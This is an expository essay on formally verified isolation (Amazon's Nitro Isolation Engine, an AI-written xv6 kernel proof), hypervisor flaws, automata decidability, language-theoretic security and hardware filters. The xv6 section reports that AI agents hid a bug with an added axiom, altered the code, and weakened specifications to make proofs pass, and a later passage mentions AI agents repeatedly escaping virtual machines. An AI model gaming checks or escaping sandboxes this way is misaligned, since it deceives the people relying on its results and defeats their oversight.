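The engine relies mainly on a set of tables in which the processor looks up the real location of each address a guest uses. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls them Stage Two translation tables. Guests can't change these tables. If two guests' tables have no page of memory in common, neither guest can directly read or write the other's memory, whatever programs it runs.

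An error in the larger hypervisor can therefore do less damage than before. The hypervisor schedules the guests, so it might still fail to run one, but it can't read a guest's memory without going through the engine.

The engine runs on every EC2 machine that uses Graviton5, a 192-core processor designed by Amazon, and customers can't turn it off. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, although the proof covers only the engine, not the larger hypervisor above it.

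### What the Nitro proof establishes

Saidi groups the proved properties under four headings:

- **Confidentiality and integrity:** no unauthorised party can read or change a guest's private data.
- **Functional correctness:** each verified operation does what its specification requires.
- **Absence of runtime errors:** the code never reaches an error that would stop it.
- **Memory safety:** the code never reads or writes outside the memory it should be using.

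The engineers prove the last three together. Each operation has a contract, made up of a precondition and a postcondition. They prove that if the precondition holds when the operation starts, the operation finishes and the postcondition holds at the end.

Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that sends the engine a request to be turned on. The processor must already be on to send the request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error code "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else unchanged. The formal version is much longer, partly because it has to cover all the checks that the engine makes first.

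To prove that code meets its contract, the engineers work out the least restrictive condition under which each operation is sure to end acceptably. If a program adds x and y and stores the result in a byte, which can hold at most 255, the condition is that x + y is at most 255. The engineers then have to prove that the contract's precondition implies this condition.

The contracts require every operation to finish, so the proof also shows that each verified operation halts. To make such proofs easier, the engineers wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of Rust that omits features that are hard to reason about, such as dynamic dispatch, in which a program chooses which code to call as it runs.

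### Comparing two runs

A monitor that watches a single run can't detect a hidden flow of information, but a proof can compare two runs. Amazon Science explains the method with two machines, A and B, that each have a public and a private register.

Suppose the public register holds 0 in machines A and B, and the private register holds 0 in A and 1 in B. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds 1. B's public register now holds 1 and A's still holds 0, so the observer can infer what the private registers hold.

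To rule out such leaks, the engineers prove a property called noninterference. If two states of the system look the same to an observer before a step, they still look the same after it and, by induction, after any number of steps. The engineers prove this for a high-level specification, in which each request to the engine is a single step, and use refinement to connect that specification to the detailed contracts.

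Strict noninterference would forbid any flow of information out of a guest, which would make the guest useless. The theorem therefore allows some flows. People have to judge whether these exceptions are reasonable, because the proof checker treats them as part of the definition.

Integrity is simpler. Integrity means that an operation on one virtual machine doesn't affect the private state of another. Mulligan formalises it as a safety property, so it doesn't require comparing runs.

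### What the Nitro proof leaves out

When Amazon announced the engine in December 2025, the models and proofs had about 260,000 lines. Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave a figure of about 330,000 in the abstract of a talk for a 2026 theorem-proving conference. The proof covers the main operations for managing virtual machines, guests' power management, various utility operations, and part of the code that handles faults. It doesn't yet cover the management of PCI devices, such as network and storage cards, or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to guests.

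This gap matters because isolation depends on the whole engine. An error in the unverified code could in principle corrupt data that the verified operations use. The theorem covers sequences of verified operations, and Amazon relies on testing for the rest.

With up to 192 cores making requests, the engine also has to prevent them from changing the same data at once. Mulligan's team proved the engine's locks correct separately, using two other verification tools, Iris and Verus. No single tool has checked the whole argument, so people have to check that the results fit together.

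Saidi states that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. They also depend on a formal description of the Graviton5 processor, and if that description contains errors, the theorem may not apply to the real chip. To look for such errors, the team generated runnable programs from its specifications and used them in tests.

Researchers can also analyse the hardware formally. Weerasena, Das and Mishra (2026), in *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization*, modelled a feature of AMD processors that encrypts each guest's memory so that even the hypervisor can't read it. They checked the model for confidentiality, integrity and availability. But they built it from AMD's specification, so the results don't rule out errors in the chips themselves. Such errors are a realistic concern, because a Google review mentioned in the paper confirmed ten security flaws in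 a comparable Intel technology.

Outsiders have so far had to rely largely on Amazon's own account of the proof. Saidi writes that the company plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. They will need to focus on the specifications and assumptions, because a computer can recheck the proofs. Rechecking an earlier version of about 250,000 lines took half an hour on an ordinary laptop.

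### The xv6 proof and the cost of verification

At 2009 costs, only companies like Amazon could afford proofs, but the cost has since fallen. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified an operating-system kernel in 102 days by having AI agents write the proofs. The kernel, xv6, is a small Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching. Its task is similar to a hypervisor's, since it has to isolate untrusted programs from the kernel and from one another.

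xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, about three-quarters as many as seL4 had. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, of which agents wrote nearly 1.27 million and other tools generated the rest. That is about 240 lines of proof for each line of code, roughly eight times the ratio for seL4.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than seven person-months on the project, even if both worked on it every day, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4. That gap overstates how much work the agents saved, because the seL4 team had to invent many of its methods, whereas Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on later tools and an existing formal model of the RISC-V processor. They also took part throughout, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

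Unlike Amazon's proof, this one covers the machine code that the computer runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But any change to the source code can move addresses throughout the machine code and break proofs everywhere. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human engineers would be willing to repair the proofs after each change, but the agents did it within several hours each time.

### Proving safety for programs nobody has seen

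xv6 has to run programs that its authors have never seen, and no algorithm can predict what every such program will do. The proof avoids this problem by not analysing the programs at all.

An ordinary program runs in user mode, in which the processor limits what it can do. The proof starts from a processor in user mode with arbitrary values in its registers and in the program's memory. It then considers everything the processor might do in one cycle, for any instruction. In each case, one of two things happens:

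- The processor stays in user mode, and only the program's own memory and registers, and similar harmless state, can have changed.
- The processor traps and passes control to the kernel at a fixed address.

By induction, this holds for any number of cycles, so no program running in user mode can corrupt the kernel. The agents had to revise their description of user mode once, because RISC-V has an instruction that lets an ordinary program put a processor core to sleep. The instruction is safe because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel.

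Hypervisor proofs can use the same strategy. If the designers prove that every attempt by a guest to read another guest's memory fails, they don't have to predict whether a guest will try.

### What people still have to check

The work uncovered 13 bugs. Ten were in the kernel and one was in a small program that comes with it. Another was in the formal model of the processor, and the model's developers agreed that it was a real error. The last was in a tool that translates the model for another proof checker.

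One of the kernel bugs arose because earlier tests had used only an emulator, a program that imitates a RISC-V computer. The emulator started with a memory-management feature switched on, but under RISC-V's specification the feature should start switched off. xv6 worked on the emulator but would have failed on hardware that follows the specification.

The agents also made mistakes that a proof checker doesn't necessarily catch. When one couldn't prove that a function was correct, it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid a bug. Others rewrote specifications to make them easier to prove. A theorem about recovering files after a crash was worthless because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full.

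Such mistakes change the theorem's claims or assumptions, so people have to read the statement carefully. In one version, the main theorem describes what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands. If the user types "echo hello world", for example, the computer may respond only with "hello world" or one of a few listed errors.

The definitions behind that statement take up 4,627 lines, and the model of the processor takes up about another 21,000. This is far less than 1.6 million lines, but someone still has to understand it. The researchers also had the proof checker list every axiom the theorem depends on, which would reveal any that an agent had added.

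The theorem is also weaker than Amazon's because it limits what the computer may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a computer that did nothing would satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 and confirmed that it does respond. They haven't proved noninterference either, so one program might still be able to obtain another's secrets.

These results suggest that writing proofs is no longer most of the work in verifying a small kernel. The slowest part for Kaashoek and Zeldovich was changing specifications that turned out to be too weak, because each change affected many existing proofs. Verifying a full commercial system would be a much larger task. Checking the xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. If the time grew in proportion to the code, a system with a million lines would need more than eight days for each complete check. Amazon's approach of separating out a small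 component therefore still makes sense.

### Flaws in Xen and KVM

Xen and KVM, two of the most widely used hypervisors, have no proof of isolation in their standard versions. In November 2026 researchers disclosed serious flaws in both.

The flaws in Xen were in grant copy, the operation that copies data between virtual machines. They let a malicious guest read and write the memory of other virtual machines on the same computer, including the one that manages the rest, according to The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026). Every version since 4.6, released in 2015, was vulnerable. Anthropic found the flaws using its AI model Claude.

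Qubes OS, a desktop operating system, protects its users by keeping their programs in separate Xen virtual machines, so much of its security depends on the hypervisor. The flaws affected every release its developers still supported.

The KVM flaw was in the code that lets a guest run its own virtual machines on AMD processors (nested virtualization). The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that security researchers rented a virtual machine from the cloud provider DigitalOcean and read about 127 gigabytes of the host computer's memory from inside it. On a shared computer, that memory can include other customers' data. In a separate test on their own server, the researchers changed the host's memory. KVM's maintainers learned of the flaw in October and released fixed versions in November.

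Neither report describes a real attack that used these flaws, and many cloud providers had left nested virtualization on AMD processors switched off. But in 2026 tests, AI agents repeatedly escaped ordinary virtual machines, according to InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026).

Programmers introduced the KVM flaw in 2022 while fixing another security flaw. A proof can help prevent such mistakes, because it has to be checked again against the changed code. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich made a repair that changed how xv6 frees the records it keeps for files, they weren't confident that it was safe until they had proved the kernel correct with the repair in place.

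Both flaws broke the kind of isolation that the Nitro proof is meant to guarantee. A proof of isolation that covered the flawed components, and modeled the hardware accurately, could not have succeeded until the flaws were fixed. But a proof might not have covered them, because copying data between guests and nesting virtual machines are complicated features that the designers of a small verified core might well leave out or verify last.

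These failures don't show how much safer Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine is in practice. Researchers have searched the public source code of Xen and KVM for flaws for many years, while the engine is new and few outsiders have been able to examine its code. The strongest evidence for its security is therefore the proof, and its short record without reported flaws adds little.

### Side channels

Even a complete proof of isolation may not cover side channels, which reveal information indirectly, for example through the time a computer takes to respond. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that checks a guessed password against the correct one character by character and stops at the first difference. Its response time therefore depends on how many characters at the start of the guess are correct.

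The two-register example shows how a proof can miss this. Suppose a program leaves the public register unchanged but takes longer when the private register holds 1. The public registers of A and B still match afterwards, so the program satisfies noninterference, but an observer with a clock can tell the machines apart. The theorem is correct, but its definition of what an observer can see doesn't include time.

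Guests on the same computer can also affect each other's timing through shared hardware. Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. One program's activity changes what a cache contains, which can change how quickly another program runs. The Spectre attack, which got around seL4's proof of confidentiality, relied on such timing differences.

In principle, researchers can add time and caches to their models. AWS has done something similar for its encryption software, s2n-tls, formally proving that secrets have a negligible influence on the software's timing. This is harder for a hypervisor, because its guests may run any program and the timing depends on processor details that manufacturers often don't publish. Saidi lists four properties for the Nitro Isolation Engine without mentioning timing.

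AWS instead reduces what its customers share. Two customers' virtual machines never use the same processor core at the same time. On most types of EC2 machine, each virtual machine has its own reserved cores for as long as it exists. On the cheaper "burstable" types, customers' virtual machines may take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears leftover data from the core between turns.

Virtual machines of certain sizes can still use the same parts of the processor's largest cache at different times. Customers who want to avoid this can choose a size that doesn't share the cache, or pay for a computer that runs no other customer's virtual machines.

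## What can be decided about a finite-state machine

The proofs about seL4, the Nitro Isolation Engine and xv6 took people or AI agents months or years of work, and no method can find such a proof for every secure program. However, a short algorithm can always determine whether a finite-state machine can reach a forbidden state. This is the main argument for building critical components this way.

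### Searching for a forbidden state

Suppose a filter protects a database by passing on only messages in the form of a date, such as 2026-12-05. The filter is a finite-state machine with 12 states. Eleven of them record how many characters of a date have arrived so far, from 0 to 10, and the last is for rejected messages. A message passes if the filter is in state 10 when the message ends. Each character is a byte with 256 possible values, so the table has 12 × 256 = 3,072 entries, or transitions.

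An algorithm can find every state the filter can reach in three steps:

1. Mark the starting state.
2. Look up where each possible byte leads from that state, and mark those states too.
3. Do the same for each newly marked state, until there are none left.

The algorithm reads each entry at most once, so it finishes within 3,072 lookups. If it never marks a forbidden state, no input of any length leads to one. If it does mark one, the path to that state is an attack that anyone can replay. The search always ends because the machine has a finite number of states, whereas for access rules in general, the search for an attack may never end on a secure system.

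Many policies depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current state. Suppose no message containing an apostrophe may pass, because attackers use apostrophes to inject commands into databases. A second machine with two states can record whether an apostrophe has appeared. Running both machines on the same message gives a combined machine with 12 × 2 = 24 states, each a pair of one state from each machine. The forbidden pair is "state 10, apostrophe seen". Starting from "state 0, no apostrophe", the search marks 13 pairs but not the forbidden one, because an apostrophe always sends the filter to its rejecting state.

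The two-state machine resembles Schneider's security automata, but the check happens before the filter is switched on. *Intersecting Dense Automata* (2026) describes this kind of search through combined machines as a core step in verifying finite-state systems.

### Comparing two filters

Suppose another team writes its own date filter, also with 12 states. *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages* (Almeida, Moreira and Reis, 2009) describes an algorithm that examines pairs of states to check whether two such filters accept exactly the same messages. Trying every message is impossible because messages can have any length.

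The comparison starts with the pair of starting states. For each of the 256 possible byte values, it looks up each filter's next state, which gives another pair, and it examines every new pair in the same way. If it reaches a pair in which one filter accepts and the other doesn't, the bytes that led there form a message on which the filters disagree. If it finds no such pair, the filters agree on every message. Each filter has 12 states, so there are 12 × 12 = 144 pairs, and the comparison takes at most 144 × 256 = 36,864 steps.

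Suppose the new filter mistakenly ignores a line break after a complete date instead of rejecting the message. The search passes through the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and so on up to (10, 10). A line break then moves the original filter to its rejecting state but leaves the new one in state 10. The algorithm reports a date followed by a line break as a message that only the new filter accepts. If both filters were correct, the search would visit only 12 pairs.

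John Hopcroft and Richard Karp published a faster version in 1971. It groups states that ought to behave alike, so if a is grouped with b and b with c, it doesn't need to compare a with c. It merges two groups for each pair it examines. The two filters together have 24 states, which allow at most 23 merges, so the comparison takes at most 23 × 256 = 5,888 steps.

These figures assume that someone has written out the tables, and a short rule can require an enormous table. For example, a rule might require the 20th character from the end to be an "a". The machine reads from left to right with no advance signal of where the message ends, so its state has to record which of the last 20 characters were "a". That takes 2^20 states, or about a million. Programmers usually write such rules as regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns. As Almeida and colleagues note, deciding whether two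 regular expressions are equivalent is complete for polynomial space, as is deciding safety for access rules that can't create subjects or objects.

### State explosion

Tables also grow when machines work together. If ten filters with 12 states each run side by side, the whole system can have up to 12^10 states, or about 62 billion, one for each combination of the filters' states. Checking all 256 byte values in each state, at a billion lookups a second, would take more than four hours for ten filters and about 31 million years for twenty.

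This multiplication is called state explosion, and 12^10 is only an upper limit. Ten copies of the date filter reading the same message always share the same state, so a search would find only 12 combinations. Machines that change state independently come much closer to the limit.

Until recently, theorists had a good argument that no algorithm could do much better than searching the combinations. *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Simulation* (2024) explains it for two machines. Take a logical formula with n variables, each true or false. One machine stores the values of half the variables and the other stores the rest, so each needs roughly 2^(n/2) states. A programmer can design them so that both accept some message if and only if some choice of values makes the formula true. Searching all the pairs of states takes about 2^n steps, as many as trying every choice of values. A much faster search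 would therefore also solve the formula much faster, which the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out.

That hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, along with the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. The practical problem is unchanged. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger formula.

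*Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (Wehar, 2025) proves a weaker limit that doesn't depend on any hypothesis. An algorithm that can take any number of machines and decide whether a single message satisfies them all must sometimes take nearly n² steps, where n is the size of the list of machines written out in full. The known methods take far longer when the list is long.

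### Checking many states at once

Testing every input involves similarly large numbers. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has a 64-bit input, and trying all 2^64 inputs at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Simulations of real circuits are much slower. According to Verification Academy's *Arm*, simulating every input to an operation on two 16-bit numbers takes 150 days of processor time, or about 330 inputs a second. At that speed, testing all 2^64 inputs would take nearly 1.8 billion years.

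Model checking automatically checks a finite-state model against a policy. Symbolic model checking searches the reachable states using formulas that describe whole sets of states. The software starts with a formula for the starting states, calculates a formula for the states reachable in one more step, and combines the two. It repeats this until the formula stops changing, then checks whether any forbidden state satisfies it.

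The formula can be short even when the set it describes is huge. If ten date filters read ten separate messages, all 62 billion combinations of their states are reachable, but the formula only has to allow each filter any of its 12 states.

Such formulas can be stored as binary decision diagrams, in which each node tests one bit and identical parts are merged. For example, half of all 64-bit inputs contain an odd number of 1s, so a list of them would have 2^63 entries. A diagram can represent the same set with 127 nodes, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. Two fully merged diagrams that test the bits in the same order are identical if and only if they represent the same function. Software can therefore prove that two circuits give the same output on all 2^64 inputs by comparing their diagrams, without trying any of the inputs.

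Decision diagrams can also shorten the comparison of filters, as in *Symbolic Algorithms for Language Equivalence and Kleene Algebra with Tests* (2014). In each state, the date filter divides the 256 bytes into at most two groups, such as digits and everything else, so 22 cases cover all 3,072 entries.

Symbolic methods don't always avoid the explosion. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that decision diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially with the number of bits, whatever order the bits are tested in. Engineers then have to divide the problem up or use other methods, which takes skilled work. Intel did this for the part of its Core i7 processor that carries out instructions, relying on symbolic simulation and dropping its usual testing of that part entirely. The work took about twenty person-years.

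### From finite-state machines to Turing machines

Finite-state machines cannot recognise some useful formats. In JSON, for example, brackets can be nested to any depth, so a program reading it has to keep count of the open ones, however many there are. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formats by the weakest type of machine that can recognise them, and calls the set of valid texts in a format a "language". In the table below, "yes" means that the question is decidable.

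| Class of language | Machine | Is this text valid? | Is any text valid? | Do two machines accept the same texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Deterministic pushdown automaton | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | Yes | Yes | No |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | Yes | No | No |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | No | No | No |

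A pushdown automaton is a finite-state machine with a stack, an unlimited memory in which it can read and remove only the top item. To match brackets, it adds an item for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. A deterministic pushdown automaton never has more than one possible move. A nondeterministic one may have several, and it accepts a text if at least one sequence of moves succeeds.

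An algorithm can decide whether a pushdown automaton will ever reach a forbidden state, even though the stack can hold infinitely many different contents. For each pair of states, the algorithm works out whether the automaton can get from one to the other and end with the stack as it was. It builds longer paths out of shorter ones and stops when it finds no new pairs, which must happen because there are only finitely many. Security therefore remains decidable with the unlimited memory of one stack, but becomes undecidable with a second, because two stacks can hold the parts of a Turing machine's tape to the left and right of its head.

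Comparing pushdown automata becomes undecidable earlier, as soon as they are allowed to guess. For any Turing machine, a programmer can write a pushdown automaton that accepts every text except a complete, correct record of that machine halting. The automaton only has to guess where the text contains a mistake and check that one place. It accepts every text if and only if the Turing machine never halts, so an algorithm that could compare this automaton with one that accepts every text would solve the halting problem.

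A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine confined to the squares that its input occupies. It has finitely many configurations on any given input, so whether it accepts that input is decidable. But for any Turing machine and input, a linear bounded automaton can be built that accepts only complete, correct records of that machine halting on that input. The automaton accepts something if and only if the machine halts, so whether a linear bounded automaton accepts any input at all is undecidable.

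### Language-theoretic security

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, turned this hierarchy into advice for designers. Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats all the valid inputs to a program as a language. A program should check each input in full against a precise definition of that language before doing anything else with it. They give two principles:

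- An input format should be no more powerful than its purpose requires, and the code that reads it should be no more powerful than the format requires.
- Programs that exchange messages must interpret them identically, so designers should choose formats for which anyone can check that two readers are equivalent.

They recommend regular formats where possible, and deterministic context-free formats where data must be nested. They consider JSON close to ideal for nested data. The fixed-length packets of ATM, a networking standard, are an example of a regular format.

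Johnson's attack on Minsky's universal machine supports the advice to check inputs. A two-state filter that let through only 0s and 1s would have blocked it, even though the machine behind the filter can compute any computable function.

Security certificates show why programs that read the same data must interpret it the same way. A browser uses a certificate to check which website it has reached. Sassaman and colleagues describe one that names www.badguy.com first, then two banks and a wildcard. The OpenSSL software returned only the first name. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every website. If an issuer checked only the first name, the owner of that site could obtain a certificate and use it to impersonate a bank.

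The same risk affects a second computer that inspects messages on their way to the first. If the two computers reassemble a message differently, an attacker can send one that passes inspection but does damage at its destination. Sassaman and colleagues criticise the traditional internet engineering rule of being liberal in accepting what others send, because programs that follow it tolerate different errors.

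However, the hierarchy is only a rough guide to difficulty. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) classes formats with length fields as at least context-sensitive, because one part of the message determines the size of another. But if the length fits in one byte, a finite-state machine with 258 states can read the message, and a few lines of code with a counter can do it more simply. Heartbleed was caused by the lack of an easy check on a length field.

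A format can also have a simple grammar and unlimited effects. Sassaman and colleagues call validating the database language SQL hopeless once it became Turing-complete, yet they also report that three popular databases parse it with deterministic grammars. A program can therefore decide whether a query is well formed, even though it may not be able to decide what the query will do. Sassaman and colleagues' practical remedy, defining the small part of SQL that an application needs and rejecting everything else, is still sound.

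In their account of the hierarchy, they wrongly treat all unambiguous grammars as deterministic, which could mislead a designer. Even-length palindromes have an unambiguous grammar, but no deterministic pushdown automaton can recognise them, because it can't tell when it has reached the middle. A designer who wants comparison to be decidable should therefore use a test for determinism, such as the LR(k) test, instead of just ruling out ambiguity.

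### Is there an "80/20" solution?

Sassaman and colleagues argue that programmers should not try to solve undecidable problems approximately, because "no '80/20' engineering approximation is possible", meaning that no modest effort will bring most of the benefit.

Tools can often prove that a program halts if it was written in good faith. Microsoft's Terminator did this for many real programs, and similar tools now compete every year. *State of the Art in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024) reports on a contest in which 59 tools were tested on 30,300 tasks about C programs, including whether programs halt. In 2026, Automizer ranked first overall for the fourth year in a row, according to its developers at Ultimate.

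Even an unreliable method can help if something reliable checks its answers. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) gave AI language models halting tasks from this contest. If a model answered that a program runs forever, it also had to supply a small automaton describing how, and Automizer could then check that automaton.

The largest counterexample so far involves the kind of programs that language-theoretic security addresses. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, many of which read complicated file formats. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026). They cover 239 points at which test programs feed data into the libraries. For each point, Claude proved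 that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude failed to prove some other targets, and it fixed bugs that blocked proofs. The proofs assume a simplified model of Linux and the processor.

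The slogan is more convincing when applied to messages from strangers. A filter that judges 99.9% of messages correctly may be useless, because an attacker will look for one it misjudges. The programmer also can't repair a stranger's message the way Claude repaired the libraries. A filter can still be safe if it rejects every message it can't judge, as the eBPF verifier rejects programs it can't verify. But then it rejects some valid messages, and two filters that give up on different messages will produce different results.

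The library proofs don't remove that problem, because they show that a program won't crash, not that it interprets its input correctly. Two libraries with such proofs could still read different names from the same certificate.

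## Security devices and languages built to be less than general-purpose

Even a finite-state filter with a flawless design can be vulnerable if it runs as a program on an ordinary processor, because a flaw in the operating system or the surrounding code may let an attacker replace it with a different program. Designers can avoid this by building the filter as a circuit that can't run programs. Alternatively, they can keep the general-purpose computer and restrict the programs it accepts.

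### Filters without a processor

Macadam argues in *Hardsec* for checking untrusted data with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip full of small logic blocks. Engineers load a configuration that fixes what each block computes and how the blocks connect. A processor fetches its instructions from memory, so an attacker who can put instructions there can make it compute anything, but an FPGA configured as a filter has no instructions to fetch.

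The circuit may still contain mistakes, but Macadam argues that they do less damage. A wrong entry in a filter's transition table may let a bad message through, but it doesn't give the attacker a computer to program. Fixed wiring also limits how far a failure can spread. If data must pass through block A and then block B, an attacker who takes over A can't rewire the chip to go around B.

A custom chip would have the same advantages, but it is expensive to develop and nobody can correct it after manufacture. Macadam cites several chips implementing TrustZone, a security feature of Arm processors, that have flaws no patch can fix in the hardware. For this reason, manufacturers often let software configure a chip's protections, but compromised software can then subvert them.

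Engineers can reconfigure an FPGA, and an attacker who could do the same could turn the filter into anything, including a processor. Reconfiguration works only through particular pins on the chip, which a hardsec device connects to a management network physically separate from the data connections. If the filter's transition table is in memory instead of in the wiring, only the management network may write to that memory. Minsky's universal machine, by contrast, keeps its table of rules on the same tape as the user's data, which made Johnson's attack possible.

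Macadam also rules out building a processor from the FPGA's own logic blocks. Engineers sometimes do this because writing software is easier than designing circuits, but it brings back the general-purpose processor that hardsec is meant to replace.

### Transform and verify

Circuits that check complicated formats are hard to design. Hardsec therefore borrows a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, which published it in a pattern for safely importing data:

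1. Software on an ordinary processor transforms the incoming data into a much simpler format.
2. An FPGA verifies that the result is in that format and discards anything that isn't.
3. Software on the protected side converts the verified data back into a usable form.

Macadam's example is a date, which the software could convert to the number of days since 1 January 1970, so that 5 December 2026 becomes 20,792. If the policy allows only dates from 2000 to 2099, the circuit only has to check that a 16-bit number is between 10,957 and 47,481. This test is stricter than the 12-state date filter, which checks only for digits and hyphens in the right places and so would accept 2026-02-31, an impossible date that the numeric format cannot represent.

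Attackers may well take over the software in the first step, since it reads whatever they send. They still can't get an overlong message or a hidden program to the protected side, because only a number in the permitted range will pass. But they can replace a true date with a false one. When the filter handles data leaving a secret network, malicious software can also leak secrets by choosing which dates to send. There are 36,525 permitted dates, so a sequence of 17 valid dates can carry a 256-bit key.

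Engineers can generate these circuits automatically from a formal grammar. In *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, Cliche, Brock and colleagues converted a JSON grammar into a pushdown automaton and then into an FPGA circuit. They placed the circuit between two virtual machines on the same chip, where it stops any message that breaks the grammar from reaching the second machine. Checking reduced the speed of the link by up to 28%, to about 10 megabits per second, which is enough for a video call.

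Their design combines restricted hardware with a hypervisor. A second circuit determines which areas of memory each virtual machine may use, and it identifies the machine by the processor core that sent the request. This works only if the hypervisor keeps each virtual machine on its own core, so the circuit's guarantee depends partly on software.

In May 2026 the NCSC issued six new principles for moving data between networks with different levels of trust, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is also phasing out its original import pattern and plans to replace it. The new guidance focuses on the whole path that data takes. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against relying on "just a single appliance" between two networks to eliminate risk.

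### Claims from vendors

Much of the case for hardsec comes from companies that sell it. Deep Secure, whose website hosts Macadam's paper, advertises "hardsec" products. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Hardware-Based Security (HardSec)* relies largely on the co-founder of Garrison, another vendor, and concludes that an FPGA is "impenetrable" if reprogramming it requires physical access. But Macadam expects operators to manage the chips over a separate network so they don't have to visit each device. Anyone who breaks into that network can reconfigure the filter.

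The article also describes a Garrison product that opens web pages on separate hardware and sends the user only a video of them. The article says this hardware is not a Turing machine, but web pages contain JavaScript, which is Turing-complete, so some part of the product must be able to run it. The restricted part can only be the link that carries the video. That link could still protect the user's computer well, because an attacker who takes over the browser can send the computer only pictures, though one of them might be a fake login page.

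### One-way links

A data diode lets data cross in one direction only, which is a simpler policy than any filter enforces. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a detector at the other, with no fibre leading back.

A diode leading into a secret network lets documents in without letting secrets out. A diode leading out of a power station lets engineers monitor the machinery remotely but not send it commands. NCC Group's *Private sector cyber resilience and the role of data diodes* recommends diodes as a practical alternative to cutting a network off completely. People on isolated networks still need to exchange data, so they carry it across on USB sticks, which can bring in malware such as Stuxnet.

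Unlike a monitor, a data diode doesn't have to detect hidden flows of information, because nothing can travel back through it, whatever the software at either end does. Like Schneider's two-state automaton, it enforces a stricter policy than its owners need.

The diode also stops the receiver from replying, and most internet connections depend on replies to confirm that data has arrived. Isode notes that applications therefore usually send data through a diode using a protocol that doesn't guarantee delivery. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, the NCSC and its partner agencies recommend a looser rule for industrial networks, under which devices inside the network must start every connection. Replies from outside still come in, so a flaw in the software that reads them could let an attacker in.

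OPSWAT's *Into the Breach* points out that a diode also doesn't inspect what crosses it, so an infected file passes as easily as a clean one. Some manufacturers therefore add an FPGA. Isode describes an import diode that accepts only data in a particular simple syntax, leaving other software to check what the data means. A matching export diode checks a cryptographic code showing that an approved process has already examined the data, so the diode is only as reliable as that process.

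### Devices simple enough to test completely

US nuclear regulators also give credit for simplicity, although they worry mainly about design errors rather than attackers. A reactor's protection system has several redundant parts, and if they all run the same software, one error can disable them all at once. Applicants usually have to show that the plant could cope with such a failure, for example by adding a backup that works differently.

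The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) lets reviewers disregard a possible failure of this kind if tests have covered every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the device's logic and every transition between its states, and the outputs were correct each time. The document is guidance for the commission's staff, so applicants may also meet the regulations in other ways.

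Suppose a circuit shuts down a reactor when at least two of four sensors report danger. The circuit has no memory and only four yes-or-no inputs, so 16 tests cover every combination. If each sensor instead sends a 12-bit reading, which the circuit compares with a limit, there are 2^48 combinations. Testing them all at a million a second would take about nine years. Engineers could test all 4,096 readings for each sensor separately, but they would need another way to show that the four comparisons don't affect one another.

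Few devices qualify. The commission states that digital control systems generally "cannot be fully tested", apart from a few with relatively simple designs. It also counts FPGA logic as software, so replacing a processor with an FPGA is not enough by itself for a device to qualify.

Testing "every possible sequence" of inputs to a device with memory would never end, unless the testers know how many states it has. The design usually gives this number, but testers can't rely on it if an attacker may have tampered with the device. Suppose the maker of the vestibule controller had secretly added a rule that opens both doors after one particular sequence of 20 inputs. The controller could still pass a test of all nine entries in its published table. With three possible inputs at each step, there are about 3.5 billion such sequences, so the hidden rule would be easier to find by examining the circuit.

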